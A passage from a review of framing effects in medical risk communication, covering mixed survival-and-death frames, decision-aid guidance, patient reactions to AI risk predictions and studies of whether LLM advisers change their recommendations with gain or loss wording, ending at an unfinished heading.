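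Choosing a frame for the patient's own good also requires the doctor to know what the patient wants. That may be easy when one treatment is clearly better. But in a choice like the one between surgery and radiation, the doctor asks the patient to choose because the doctor doesn't know whether the next few months or the next five years matter more to them.

Director's remaining case depends mostly on the claim that framing is unavoidable. If a mixed frame removed the effect, a doctor could avoid steering patients by giving both numbers, as the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp recommended. Chwang has two reasons to doubt that this works. The word "survival" might make some patients too optimistic even when the death rate follows it, and patients might cling to whichever number they hear first. In that case "90 survive and 10 die" and "10 die and 90 survive" would be two new frames.

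### Experiments with mixed frames

One of the earliest tests gives some support to Chwang's first worry. O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, asked 208 visitors to an open day at a Canadian cancer institute and 216 nursing students to choose between drug treatments described by the chance of surviving, the chance of dying or both. Preferences depended most on whether the description contained the word "survive", so adding the survival rate to a death rate changed them, but adding the death rate to a survival rate did little. The effect was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so the study is better evidence about which words matter than about which treatment they favour.

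Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, found a similar pattern with a version of the lung cancer problem. Of 100 surgical patients, 50 lived through the operation and 40 were alive after five years. All 100 radiation patients lived through treatment, but only 20 were alive after five years. The researchers randomly assigned first-year medical students in China, 404 of whom gave usable answers, to read about survivors, deaths or both, and to choose for themselves or advise a patient. Their average answers, from 1 (confident choice of radiation) to 6 (confident choice of surgery), were:

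| | Survival frame | Mixed frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Students advising a patient favoured surgery significantly more after the survival or mixed frame than after the mortality frame. The survival and mixed frames did not differ significantly. When students chose for themselves, the frame had no significant effect, although the averages fell in the same order.

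The comparison between the survival and mixed frames is imprecise because each group had about 70 students. Among students advising a patient, the mixed frame's average was 0.38 points below the survival frame's, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points either way. The mixed frame may have had the same effect as the survival frame, or it may have removed a good part of that effect. Its average was about 70% of the way from the mortality frame's average to the survival frame's, but the data are also compatible with a true position halfway.

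The mortality wording in this study left little room for the mistake that Macchi and Zulato think readers of the original lung cancer problem made, which was to add up the deaths. It said that 50 patients died from surgery and that 10 of the 50 survivors died by the end of five years. The frame still changed the advice that students gave.

Peng and colleagues describe a third experiment with the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues (2002) showed people graphs of how many patients were still alive over time, graphs of how many had died, or both. People who saw only the mortality graphs were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than those in either other group.

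These results have two possible explanations. People who read both numbers may be choosing as they would when fully informed, and a survival rate alone may happen to give them much the same understanding. In that case, the mortality frame would be the one that distorts. Or the word "survive" may draw attention even when the deaths are also stated, as Chwang suspects. None of the three experiments can distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what the participants would choose without any frame. Testing a version such as "90 do not die and 10 die", which gives both outcomes without the word "survive", would help. DeKay's full descriptions came close to this, and people gambled more often when the full description used "die" than when it used "saved", so the choice of words can evidently matter even when no information is missing.

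A mixed frame has a more modest advantage that doesn't depend on the explanation. If every doctor in a hospital says "90 survive and 10 die", two similar patients will no longer make different choices because one doctor prefers to talk about survivors and the other about deaths, though the wording might still push both in the same direction.

There is little evidence on Chwang's second worry, that the number a patient hears first will dominate. Hanna and Director share it, but Yeo cites an experiment that found no such order effect. Even if the order matters, it should matter less than leaving one number out, because the patient still learns both.

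Chwang would rather remove the effect than look for neutral wording, and cites an experiment in which people who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment showed no framing effect. Explaining the effect to patients looks less promising. In the beef experiment, most people who had given different ratings kept them after learning that the descriptions were equivalent, and hardly anyone changed after reading the arguments. But those participants had nothing at stake, and the arguments included one for keeping their ratings. A patient deciding about surgery might take more notice of the explanation.

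### Guidance for patient decision aids

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options for a medical decision and their likely results. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration publishes the best-known advice on writing them. Its early checklist, from the mid-2000s, asked developers to use both positive and negative frames, for example by showing survival and death rates together.

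In 2021 the collaboration again reviewed the evidence on presenting probabilities, in two articles that contain 35 recommendations. One article reports strong evidence for describing the results of tests and screening by giving the rate of an outcome under each option, or the absolute difference between the rates. It also reports that simple graphics can reduce common errors of judgement, but badly designed ones can mislead.

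Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker are comparing all 35 recommendations with the findings of the Making Numbers Meaningful review. The evidence is strong for some recommendations and mixed, weaker or missing for others. They warn that no single format is best for every purpose. Relative differences, such as "cuts the risk by half", influence people's intentions more, but people calculate more accurately with absolute figures. A writer therefore has to decide whether to persuade or inform before looking up the best format.

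Advice for doctors is similar. *Communicating Numeric Risk Information to Patients* (2025) recommends giving numbers as well as words, making the numbers easy to use, explaining what they mean for the decision, admitting uncertainty, and asking patients to repeat the information in their own words. Asking them to repeat it could reveal that a patient has heard "10 die" as "at least 10 die", or hasn't realised that the other 90 survive.

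Stating both outcomes fits this advice better than Yeo's other suggestion, putting "exactly" before a single number. A survival rate is an estimate from past patients, and "exactly 10 in 100 die" could suggest that 10 of the next 100 patients are sure to die. "Of 100 people who had this operation, 90 were alive a month later and 10 had died" describes only past patients and gives both outcomes, so the reader doesn't have to infer one from the other.

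Giving the result of the usual treatment in the same form would also help. People may react to the frame partly because they are using the doctor's choice of words to guess whether a survival rate is good or bad. A patient who hears that 90 survive and 10 die with the new operation, compared with 85 and 15 with the old one, doesn't have to guess. A doctor who thinks the new operation is better can also say so, and the patient can ask why.

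The main drawback of stating both sides may be that patients report more side effects than they would after reading only the gain frame. A gain frame reduced reported symptoms compared with a loss frame in some trials, including the influenza vaccine trial. Those trials don't show whether patients would keep that benefit if they read that 60 in 100 people avoid a sore arm and 40 in 100 get one.

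## Do patients react to an AI's risk prediction as they do to a published statistic?

No published trial appears to answer this question. The framing experiments in the Making Numbers Meaningful review date from 2020 or earlier and used published or invented statistics. Patients now also see figures from machine learning software, which finds patterns in past patients' records and uses them to predict what will happen to a new patient. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) describes these predictions as increasingly common in health tools for patients.

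A direct test would show people the same risk in a gain or a loss frame, attribute it to either AI or a doctor, and ask how large the risk seems and how much it worries them. Two experiments varied both the frame and the source but measured other outcomes. In one, Wood's (2025) dissertation *Message Framing, Source, and Personality in Older Adults' Perceptions and Behavioral Intentions*, older adults received gain-framed or loss-framed treatment recommendations from AI, a human provider or both. The outcomes were trust and intended adherence. The source consistently affected how comfortable and trusting people felt, and many wanted a human involved. Wood's summary of the findings mentions no effect of the frame.

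In the other experiment, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023, *Ethics 4.0*) asked 524 people, mostly in Brazil and Portugal, to judge a human or robot carer whose patient refused medication. The carer argued from either the benefits of taking the drug or the harms of refusing it, which is goal framing, but gave no risk figures. Neither experiment shows whether a survival rate from an AI affects patients differently from the same rate in a leaflet.

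### How an AI's prediction differs

A published statistic describes a group, such as 100 people who had an operation, while an AI's prediction is a figure for one patient, based on details such as age and test results. Patients might take a personal figure more seriously and so react more strongly to its wording. They might also doubt that the software understands their case. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes nine experiments in which people were less willing to receive care from AI than from humans, partly because they thought AI would overlook what was unique about them, which researchers call "uniqueness neglect". Describing the care as personalised reduced this resistance.

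A personal prediction still depends on a group. Software is well calibrated if about 8 in 100 of the patients it gives an 8% risk have the bad outcome. It may be miscalibrated at a hospital whose patients differ from those whose records it was trained on. A patient can't detect this from their own outcome, because either outcome is possible at 8%.

Software can also update its prediction after every blood test, whereas a leaflet may give the same figure for years. The previous prediction then becomes a natural reference point, so the patient may react more to the change than to the new figure.

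Finally, software can give every patient the same wording, whereas surgeons choose their own. If half of a hospital's surgeons gave survival figures, half gave death figures, and patients reacted as people did in the 1982 lung cancer experiment, about 66% would choose surgery. A program that showed only survival figures would raise that to 75%, and one that showed only deaths would lower it to 58%. The hospital couldn't detect the wording's effect by comparing its patients, because they would all have read the same thing. But one edit to the program could give everyone both numbers.

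Like a standard consent form, a program with fixed wording also tells patients nothing about a treatment through its choice of frame.

### The arithmetic of updates and intervals

Suppose software puts a patient's risk of dying within a year at 4% in March and 8% in June. In the loss frame the figure has doubled, while in the gain frame it has slipped from 96% to 92%. The same thing happens with intervals, which show the range in which the software places the risk, and with errors:

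| | Loss frame | Gain frame |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 4% to 8%: a rise of 100% | 96% to 92%: a fall of about 4% |
| Interval | 5% to 15%: the top is 3 times the bottom | 85% to 95%: the top is 1.12 times the bottom |
| Miscalibration | 10% shown, 20% true: half the true figure | 90% shown, 80% true: 1.13 times the true figure |

In both frames, the update is 4 percentage points, and the interval and the error are 10 points each. The frame matters only to readers who pay attention to ratios, as many seem to do when they read that a drug "cuts the risk by half".

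Prospect theory predicts a smaller difference between the frames than the ratios suggest. On the value curve Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about money, the change from 4 to 8 deaths is worth 2.85 units (8^0.88 − 4^0.88), and the change from 96 to 92 survivors is worth 2.04 (96^0.88 − 92^0.88). The update would seem about 40% larger in the loss frame, before any extra weight for losses. This calculation measures both figures from zero. If a patient measured from the March figure instead, the change would be 4 in either frame, and the curve would give no difference in size.

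Ratios could also affect when a patient hears about a change in risk. Suppose an app sends an alert when the displayed figure changes by more than a tenth of its starting value. If the app displays the risk of death, a patient who starts at 4% gets an alert once the risk passes 4.4%. If it displays survival, the figure has to fall from 96% to below 86.4%, when the risk of death is above 13.6%, more than three times its starting level. Programmers can avoid this difference by basing alerts on the odds, the chance of an outcome divided by the chance of its opposite. If the risk of death rises from 4% to 8%, the odds of death rise from 4/96 to 8/92, a factor of 2.09, and the odds of survival fall by the same factor.

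A change in a prediction looks bigger in whichever frame has the smaller number, so the gain frame is sometimes the more dramatic one. *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* (Parsons, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, survive for a median of 9 to 16 months. If software lowers its estimate of a patient's chance of surviving two years from 8% to 4%, the gain frame shows that chance cut in half, while the loss frame shows the risk of death rising from 92% to 96%.

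When a prediction is given as a range, the frame could change how far patients trust it as well as how large the risk seems. A patient told that the chance of harm is "between 5% and 15%" may conclude that the software is guessing, while one told that the chance of avoiding harm is "between 85% and 95%" may find the same prediction precise. This follows only if patients judge a range by the ratio of its upper end to its lower end, and an experiment would have to show that they do.

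### Does the AI label weaken a number?

The 2026 survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* offers the closest comparison between AI and an ordinary statistic. Participants read scenarios about conditions such as sepsis, colon cancer and heart failure, in which a doctor recommended an action alone, with a conventional risk calculator or with AI. The odds of saying they were likely rather than unlikely to follow the advice were 0.84 times as high with AI as with the calculator (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.99). Among people who answered either "likely" or "unlikely", if 50 in 100 said they were likely to follow the advice with the calculator, about 46 in 100 would say so with AI.

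That is a small penalty, and the interval nearly includes no difference. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) also found a penalty in two preregistered studies with 2,280 people. They gave everyone identical medical advice and changed only its label. People rated the advice as less reliable and less worth following when the label mentioned AI, even if it also named a human physician. The experiments on uniqueness neglect found instead that a physician's involvement removed the resistance to AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) reports the same split among earlier studies. In some, people accepted a doctor with AI as readily as a doctor alone, and in others they trusted the doctor less.

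If patients give an AI's figure less weight, its frame should also matter less, so these studies suggest slightly smaller framing effects for AI predictions. But distrust of a source could also make people rely on their first impression instead of thinking about the number, which would make the frame matter more.

Reactions also seem to depend on whether the news is good or bad. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies by Piotr Gaczek and colleagues. People were less willing to follow AI than a human when the assessment was good news, such as symptoms that needed no medical care. They found good news from AI less trustworthy, and the effect was stronger among people with high health anxiety. Telling people that many other users were satisfied reduced it.

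The good and bad news in those studies were different facts, whereas gain and loss frames describe the same fact. If people distrust AI only when the risk is low, they should distrust "2% will die" and "98% will survive" equally, and the framing effect should stay the same. If a reassuring tone is enough to make them suspicious, a gain frame from AI would calm them less than one from a doctor, and the gap between the frames would shrink. It should shrink most among anxious patients, whom gain frames are most often meant to help.

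*Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians*, a survey of men whose prostate cancer was being monitored instead of treated, did not find a similar pattern. The men's responses to AI recommending treatment and AI recommending continued monitoring did not differ significantly. Only about 110 men answered, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The most common response was to consider the AI's advice and then ask a doctor or do more research. A patient who does that will probably come across the same risk worded differently before deciding, which should also weaken the effect of the first framing.

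### Experiments that framed an AI's own numbers

The best test of a framed AI prediction about one person comes from hiring. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, asked 750 online participants to act as recruiters and decide which candidates to interview. They saw each candidate's grades and work experience, along with a machine-learning prediction worded as an "80% probability of success", a "20% probability of failure" or both. The AI had a human name and photograph, a robot name and picture, or no identity.

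The frame did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, and its effect did not depend on the AI's identity. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the grades and work experience drew attention away from the wording. If so, framing effects would be smaller in a clinic than in an experiment with a single number, because patients usually have other information too, such as symptoms and a doctor's opinion.

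The study's measure of agreement may have hidden an effect, though. The study counted people as agreeing with the AI if they invited a candidate with at least a 50% chance of success or turned down one with a lower chance. If the gain frame made people keener on every candidate, they would agree more often about strong candidates and less often about weak ones, and their overall agreement might hardly change. Also, only 360 of the 749 people in the analysis passed both attention checks. So the study is weak evidence that framing an AI's prediction has no effect.

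An AI's prediction often comes with a second number that someone has to frame: how often the software is right. In Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students in Spain classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease with help from an AI that always got one type of sample wrong. Some read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. During the assisted phase, they misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong at these rates:

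| Information about the AI | Errors on those samples | Later estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 27.3% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 35.0% |
| None | 29% | 22.3% |

The 7-point difference in errors between the two frames is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is about 12 points. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without information, and only in the second half of the assisted phase. Oddly, the last column shows that students who had read the positive frame thought the AI was wrong more often. Their estimates also varied much more, so some of them may have mistakenly entered the percentage the AI got right instead of the percentage it got wrong.

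Vicente and Matute describe mixed results from earlier work. Kim and Song found that people trusted an AI less after reading either "80% accuracy" or a "20% error rate" than after reading nothing about its accuracy, with no difference between the two. Lacson and colleagues, however, found that the frame affected how people used an automated aid. Together, these experiments suggest that framing an AI's accuracy has effects about as modest as framing other attributes. They don't show what happens when the patient's own risk is framed, but the two frames could work together. For example, "You have a 95% chance of avoiding a stroke, and the software is 90% accurate" is reassuring about both the risk and the software, and a trial that changed both frames at once couldn't separate their effects.

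In *Does AI communication strategy matter for health persuasion?* (2026), a study of goal framing, loss framing also made no significant difference when AI characters taught people about eye care, such as resting their eyes from screens. The topic was barely threatening, and the groups differed before the experiment began, so the study is weak evidence about reactions to predictions of serious illness.

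### What doctors and patients do with a prediction

Doctors read many predictions before patients do. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, tested ways of presenting a machine-learning prognosis to 51 American oncologists. The oncologists read descriptions of three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, they estimated survival time and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care or discuss the patient's wishes for future care. They then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The prediction was absolute ("18 to 24 months"), relative to the doctor's other patients ("a poor prognosis"), or both.

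An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from an established prognostic index. These are the changes from a starting accuracy of 54.9%:

| Presentation | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Absolute | +27.4 (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Relative | +2.0 (−11.1 to 15.0) |
| Both | +33.4 (23.9 to 42.8) |

Parikh and colleagues centred the absolute range on the answer they counted as correct, so the improvement mostly shows that oncologists accepted the algorithm's figure. Their recommendations for the two kinds of care hardly changed, rising by 0.7 and 1.3 points. The trial compared absolute with relative information and never restated life expectancy as a risk of death, so it doesn't test gain and loss frames. It suggests that an AI's figure can change a doctor's estimate without changing the plan. Similarly, framing the figure as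 a gain or a loss might have about the usual effect on how large a risk seems and less effect on choice.

Ngai and colleagues interviewed 15 lay people to study how they interpret such figures. The participants, who averaged 28 years old and mostly had a background in science or technology, explored a program that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes. They imagined that sample data was their own and varied the age, weight and smoking status to see how the prediction changed. The study didn't compare frames or measure emotion.

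Several participants couldn't tell whether the percentage meant having diabetes now or getting it later, or whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. A gain frame wouldn't solve this, because "92% will not" is as vague about time as "8% will". This confusion should add noise that makes any framing effect harder to detect. Participants also trusted the program less when it contradicted their expectations, for example when a lower weight raised the predicted risk. The fracture patients in Kalluru and colleagues' trial similarly held on to their earlier beliefs. Such strong beliefs would shrink framing effects.

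The program's colours, however, could strengthen the framing effect. Participants took green to mean a good result and red a bad one, and Ngai and colleagues warn that people who see green may skip the details. Showing the survival rate in green and the death rate in red would add a second signal to the frame.

Most evidence about feelings concerns what people fear might happen. Parsons and colleagues interviewed 13 patients with glioblastoma, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons about a program that predicts life expectancy. Some patients and caregivers worried that its predictions could take away hope or cause confusion. The interviewees didn't receive predictions of their own. They read that the program was 90% accurate for life expectancy, and that description is itself a gain frame.

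*Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* (Hassan, Slight and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 studies, with mixed evidence on anxiety. Family physicians in one study thought that predictions could make high-risk patients more anxious, while in another, personalised information before surgery seemed to reduce anxiety. The review counts conventional-looking tools such as a surgical risk calculator as AI, so its results may apply equally to statistics without an AI label. The results suggest that the size of a patient's risk affects worry, but they do not suggest that framing matters more when AI supplies the number.

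The surrounding explanation might strongly affect how patients react. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026) randomly assigned 120 people awaiting surgery in Türkiye to one of two five-to-seven-minute conversations with a nurse. One explained that AI supports clinicians without replacing them and that the care team remains responsible. The other covered routine preparation. Anxiety before surgery was 2.56 points lower after the conversation about AI, a d of about 0.9, compared with 0.25 for framing in the 84-country experiment on pandemic messages.

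The patients and nurses knew which conversation they were having, and patients answered immediately, so some of this large effect may come from patients wanting to please. None of the patients received an AI prediction. Still, the trial is a reason to keep the explanation of the AI's role identical in both frames.

### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could recruit patients who are about to learn their own risk of an event such as a heart attack within ten years. A well-calibrated machine-learning model would calculate every patient's risk from hospital records. Each patient would read the result in a gain or a loss frame, with one of three descriptions of its source: the records of similar patients, a doctor's estimate for this patient, or an AI's estimate for this patient. A doctor would review and endorse the figures given to the second group, so that all three descriptions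 were true. Comparing the doctor and AI groups would show the effect of attributing the estimate to an AI, and comparing the doctor and records groups would show the effect of describing the figure as a personal estimate.

All six groups would need the same notation, colours and accuracy statement. No patient should see the other frame, or an icon array that reveals it, before answering. Patients would rate how large the risk seems and how worried they are, before and after reading, and say what they would choose. For a modest decision, such as whether to book another blood test, the researchers could also record what patients did.

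The trial would need to be much larger than most framing experiments because it compares two framing effects. Suppose the frame changes perceived probability by d = 0.4 when a doctor gives the figure and by only d = 0.2 when an AI does. An 80% chance of detecting the first effect requires about 100 people per frame. The same chance of detecting the difference between the two effects requires about 785 people per group, or about 4,700 patients across the six groups.

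The same number of patients would be enough to detect a fall in the effect on worry from 0.30 to 0.15, if the analysis adjusts for worry before reading. If the frame's effect on worry is only 0.12 and is halved when the risk comes from an AI, the trial would need nearly six times as many patients. Finding no significant difference in a few hundred people would therefore be very weak evidence that framing has the same effect for both sources.

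A follow-up some months later could test how patients react when their predicted risk changes, by showing them the old and new figures together in their original frame. If people judge changes by ratios, the frame should make much more difference for a patient whose risk has gone from 4% to 8% than for one whose risk has gone from 44% to 48%, though both risks rose by four points.

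## Does an AI adviser change its advice with the frame?

A patient who reads "10 in 100 die" in a leaflet can type that figure into a chatbot and ask what to do. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) cites a survey in which 17% of US adults used AI chatbots for health advice every month. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that produce text.

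The frame may affect the patient a second time, through the AI's reply. If a patient types that 10 in 100 people die after an operation, an LLM can easily work out that 90 in 100 survive, and could give the same advice for either number. But the death figure might lead it to advise against the operation, describe it as more dangerous, or repeat the word "die" without mentioning the survivors.

In an early test, Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave LLMs a version of the lung cancer problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of its replies when given survival figures and 12% when given mortality figures. This 63-point gap compares with 34 points among human physicians, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, who also reports that the researchers told the model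 to answer as 500 different clinicians. Because one model played all 500 clinicians, their number doesn't make the result more general. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the same case. Both models are now obsolete, so the study isn't evidence about current chatbots.

### Advice about a single chance of success

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much broader test using 240 scenarios, 60 each on healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each one, someone is considering a serious step, such as starting a treatment or signing a settlement, and asks what to do.

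Each scenario appears with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. In one scenario, a patient with a chronic condition reports either a "60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome" or a "40% chance that it will not". The researchers call the third wording neutral, but it also names the good outcome, so they mainly compare the gain and loss frames.

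Seven LLMs answered each prompt without seeing the other wordings. They had to give a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) and rate the risk of the proposed step from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then compared each model's answers to different wordings of the same scenario at the same probability.

The model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete sets, but only 42 sets (0.63%) switched between yes and no. The most common change, in 1,301 sets, was from uncertain in the gain frame to no in the loss frame. In another 681 sets, the recommendation went from yes in the gain frame to uncertain in the loss frame. Together these make up 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was nearly always more negative in the loss frame.

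| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no | Extra risk in loss frame (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

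GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the overall figure. Across the other six models, an average of about 27% of recommendations still depended on the frame.

The frame mattered most when success was unlikely. The loss frame raised the risk rating by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. If the same holds for medical questions, the wording would matter most for seriously ill patients considering a treatment that usually fails.

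The models had to choose one of three labels, so a slight change of tone could have moved an answer from "uncertain" to "no". To check whether the replies themselves differed, Zhang and colleagues asked three people to rate 140 pairs of them without knowing the model or the frame. The raters thought replies to the loss frame presented the step as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). Their ratings of how certain the replies sounded did not differ significantly. The differences in risk and guidance are real but modest. The raters agreed only moderately, and a reply that repeated the user's figure could have revealed its frame.

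Zhang and colleagues pool the four fields and give no separate result for healthcare, so 32.4% isn't an estimate for medical advice. Most of their scenarios have no correct answer. A patient who writes "a 40% chance that it will not work" may be hinting at reluctance, and a human adviser might reasonably respond to that. But reluctance doesn't make a treatment more dangerous, so it doesn't justify the rise in risk ratings.

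### Rewriting the probability before the model reads it

Zhang and colleagues next tried to make the advice more consistent. They used 32 scenarios in more conversational language and three of the models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model answered every prompt three times, which shows how much the advice varies by chance. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.2% for answers to the gain and loss versions.

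The more successful of their two remedies is "probability canonicalization", which means putting every probability into one standard form. It works like this:

1. Find the probability in the user's message and the outcome it describes, for example a 40% chance that a treatment will not work.
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the chance of the opposite outcome, here a 60% chance that the treatment will work.
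3. Replace the user's wording with a standard sentence that gives the chance of the good outcome first and the chance of missing it second.
4. Send the rewritten message to the LLM.

This turns any gain or loss frame into a mixed frame. The share of recommendations that differed between frames fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the difference in risk ratings disappeared.

The method was almost certain to pass this test, because the rewriting gives the patient who typed 60% and the patient who typed 40% the same message. Any remaining disagreement is the kind that occurs when a model answers one question twice. Canonicalization therefore reliably treats the two patients alike, but this doesn't show that the advice is good. The standard sentence always begins with the good outcome, which could tilt everybody's advice in the same direction.

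Outside a benchmark, the second step can also go wrong, because not every medical outcome has a simple opposite. For example, software that turned "20% get worse" into "80% get better" would introduce an unsupported claim, since some of the 80% may stay the same.

The other remedy was to leave the user's wording alone and tell the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing. Disagreement fell only to 22.8%. *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) found that a general warning had even less effect. It made an OpenAI model's replies 50% longer and full of remarks about cognitive biases, but reduced the biases by only 6.9% overall.

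### Choices between a safe option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand tested risky-choice framing in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026). They wrote a gain and a loss version of four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario offers a safe option and a gamble, like those in the disease problem. They collected 11,519 choices from six LLMs.

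When the models read only the scenario, all six chose the safe option less often in the loss frame. The gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points, compared with 50 among the students who answered the original disease problem in 1981.

The researchers also let the models read more before choosing. Seven information cards compared the options on matters such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case, and a model could open up to two, three or four of them. These are the gaps in percentage points:

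| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Two cards reduced the gap in every model. More cards usually helped further, but the gap grew again in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini.

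The reduction is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the cards' details count against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time in the gain frame, but in the loss frame they often preferred the gamble until the cards gave them reasons to avoid it. The gap would therefore have shrunk even if the models had stayed just as sensitive to the wording. The cards also describe outcomes both as saved and as lost, so opening them may have worked partly as a mixed frame does. The models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, which may also have affected their choices.

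For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths, the version closest to the famous disease problem. These models may have been reproducing a pattern from their training data or reacting to the mention of deaths. When the models had no cards, rewording the scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame also changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. One scenario in one wording, like the lung cancer case in the 2024 test, is therefore a poor measure of how a model generally behaves.

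Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students at Penn State University. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in gain scenarios and 49% in loss scenarios. There was no clear difference when they opened more cards. This can't show that information protects people from framing, because every student saw the outbreak and the fund as gains, then the storm and the wildfire as losses, so the topic and the order changed along with the frame. The students also decided how many cards to open, and opened fewer in the later scenarios.

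The frame can change an AI model's probability estimates without changing its choice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use. In the standard framing problem, Jev chose the sure option in every response to the gain frame and 97% of responses to the loss frame. But the loss frame raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, Jev always chose the sure option, and the loss frame lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. The frame would hardly affect a program that used only Jev's choices, but it could substantially change the behaviour of one that acted when a probability passed some threshold.

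### Do reasoning models avoid the effect?

Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through a problem before answering. They relied on Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), who found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that such models were largely insensitive to gains and losses.

Ge and colleagues gave 20 LLMs and 360 people choices between gambles for money. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, regardless of the order of the options or the frame. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were affected by both, and the frame affected them more than it affected people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for this difference.

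The gain and loss versions probably describe different outcomes, though. Under Ge and colleagues' formula, a person or chatbot counts as consistent if their preferred option reverses between the two versions. That makes sense if the loss version turns a chance of winning $100 into a chance of losing $100, because the option with the best average prize then has the worst average loss. But someone who avoids risks with gains and takes them with losses, as prospect theory predicts, would also count as consistent. The result therefore doesn't show that people are less affected than chatbots by the difference between "90% survive" and "10% die".

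Zhang and colleagues' results also count against the idea that reasoning is enough to prevent framing effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues tested as a reasoning model, changed its recommendation in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' matched sets, and so did GPT-5. The likeliest explanation is that the tasks differ. A gamble for money states every payoff, so a model can calculate which option is worth more. But a patient who reports a 60% chance that a treatment will work hasn't said how much it would help or what would happen if it failed, so the model can't calculate the best choice. Many medical questions are like this. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* reports similarly disappointing results for reasoning versions of two open models, tested for seven other kinds of bias in 1,273 clinical cases.

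People now use newer models than any tested in the framing experiments. Chandramouli and Gernand used one, Claude Opus 5.5, to write their alternative wordings but didn't test it. Newer models may react less to the frame, but Zhang and colleagues' figures give only mixed support for this. GPT-4o-mini, one of the oldest models, was the most sensitive, but GPT-5 changed its advice slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

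### How the patient words the question

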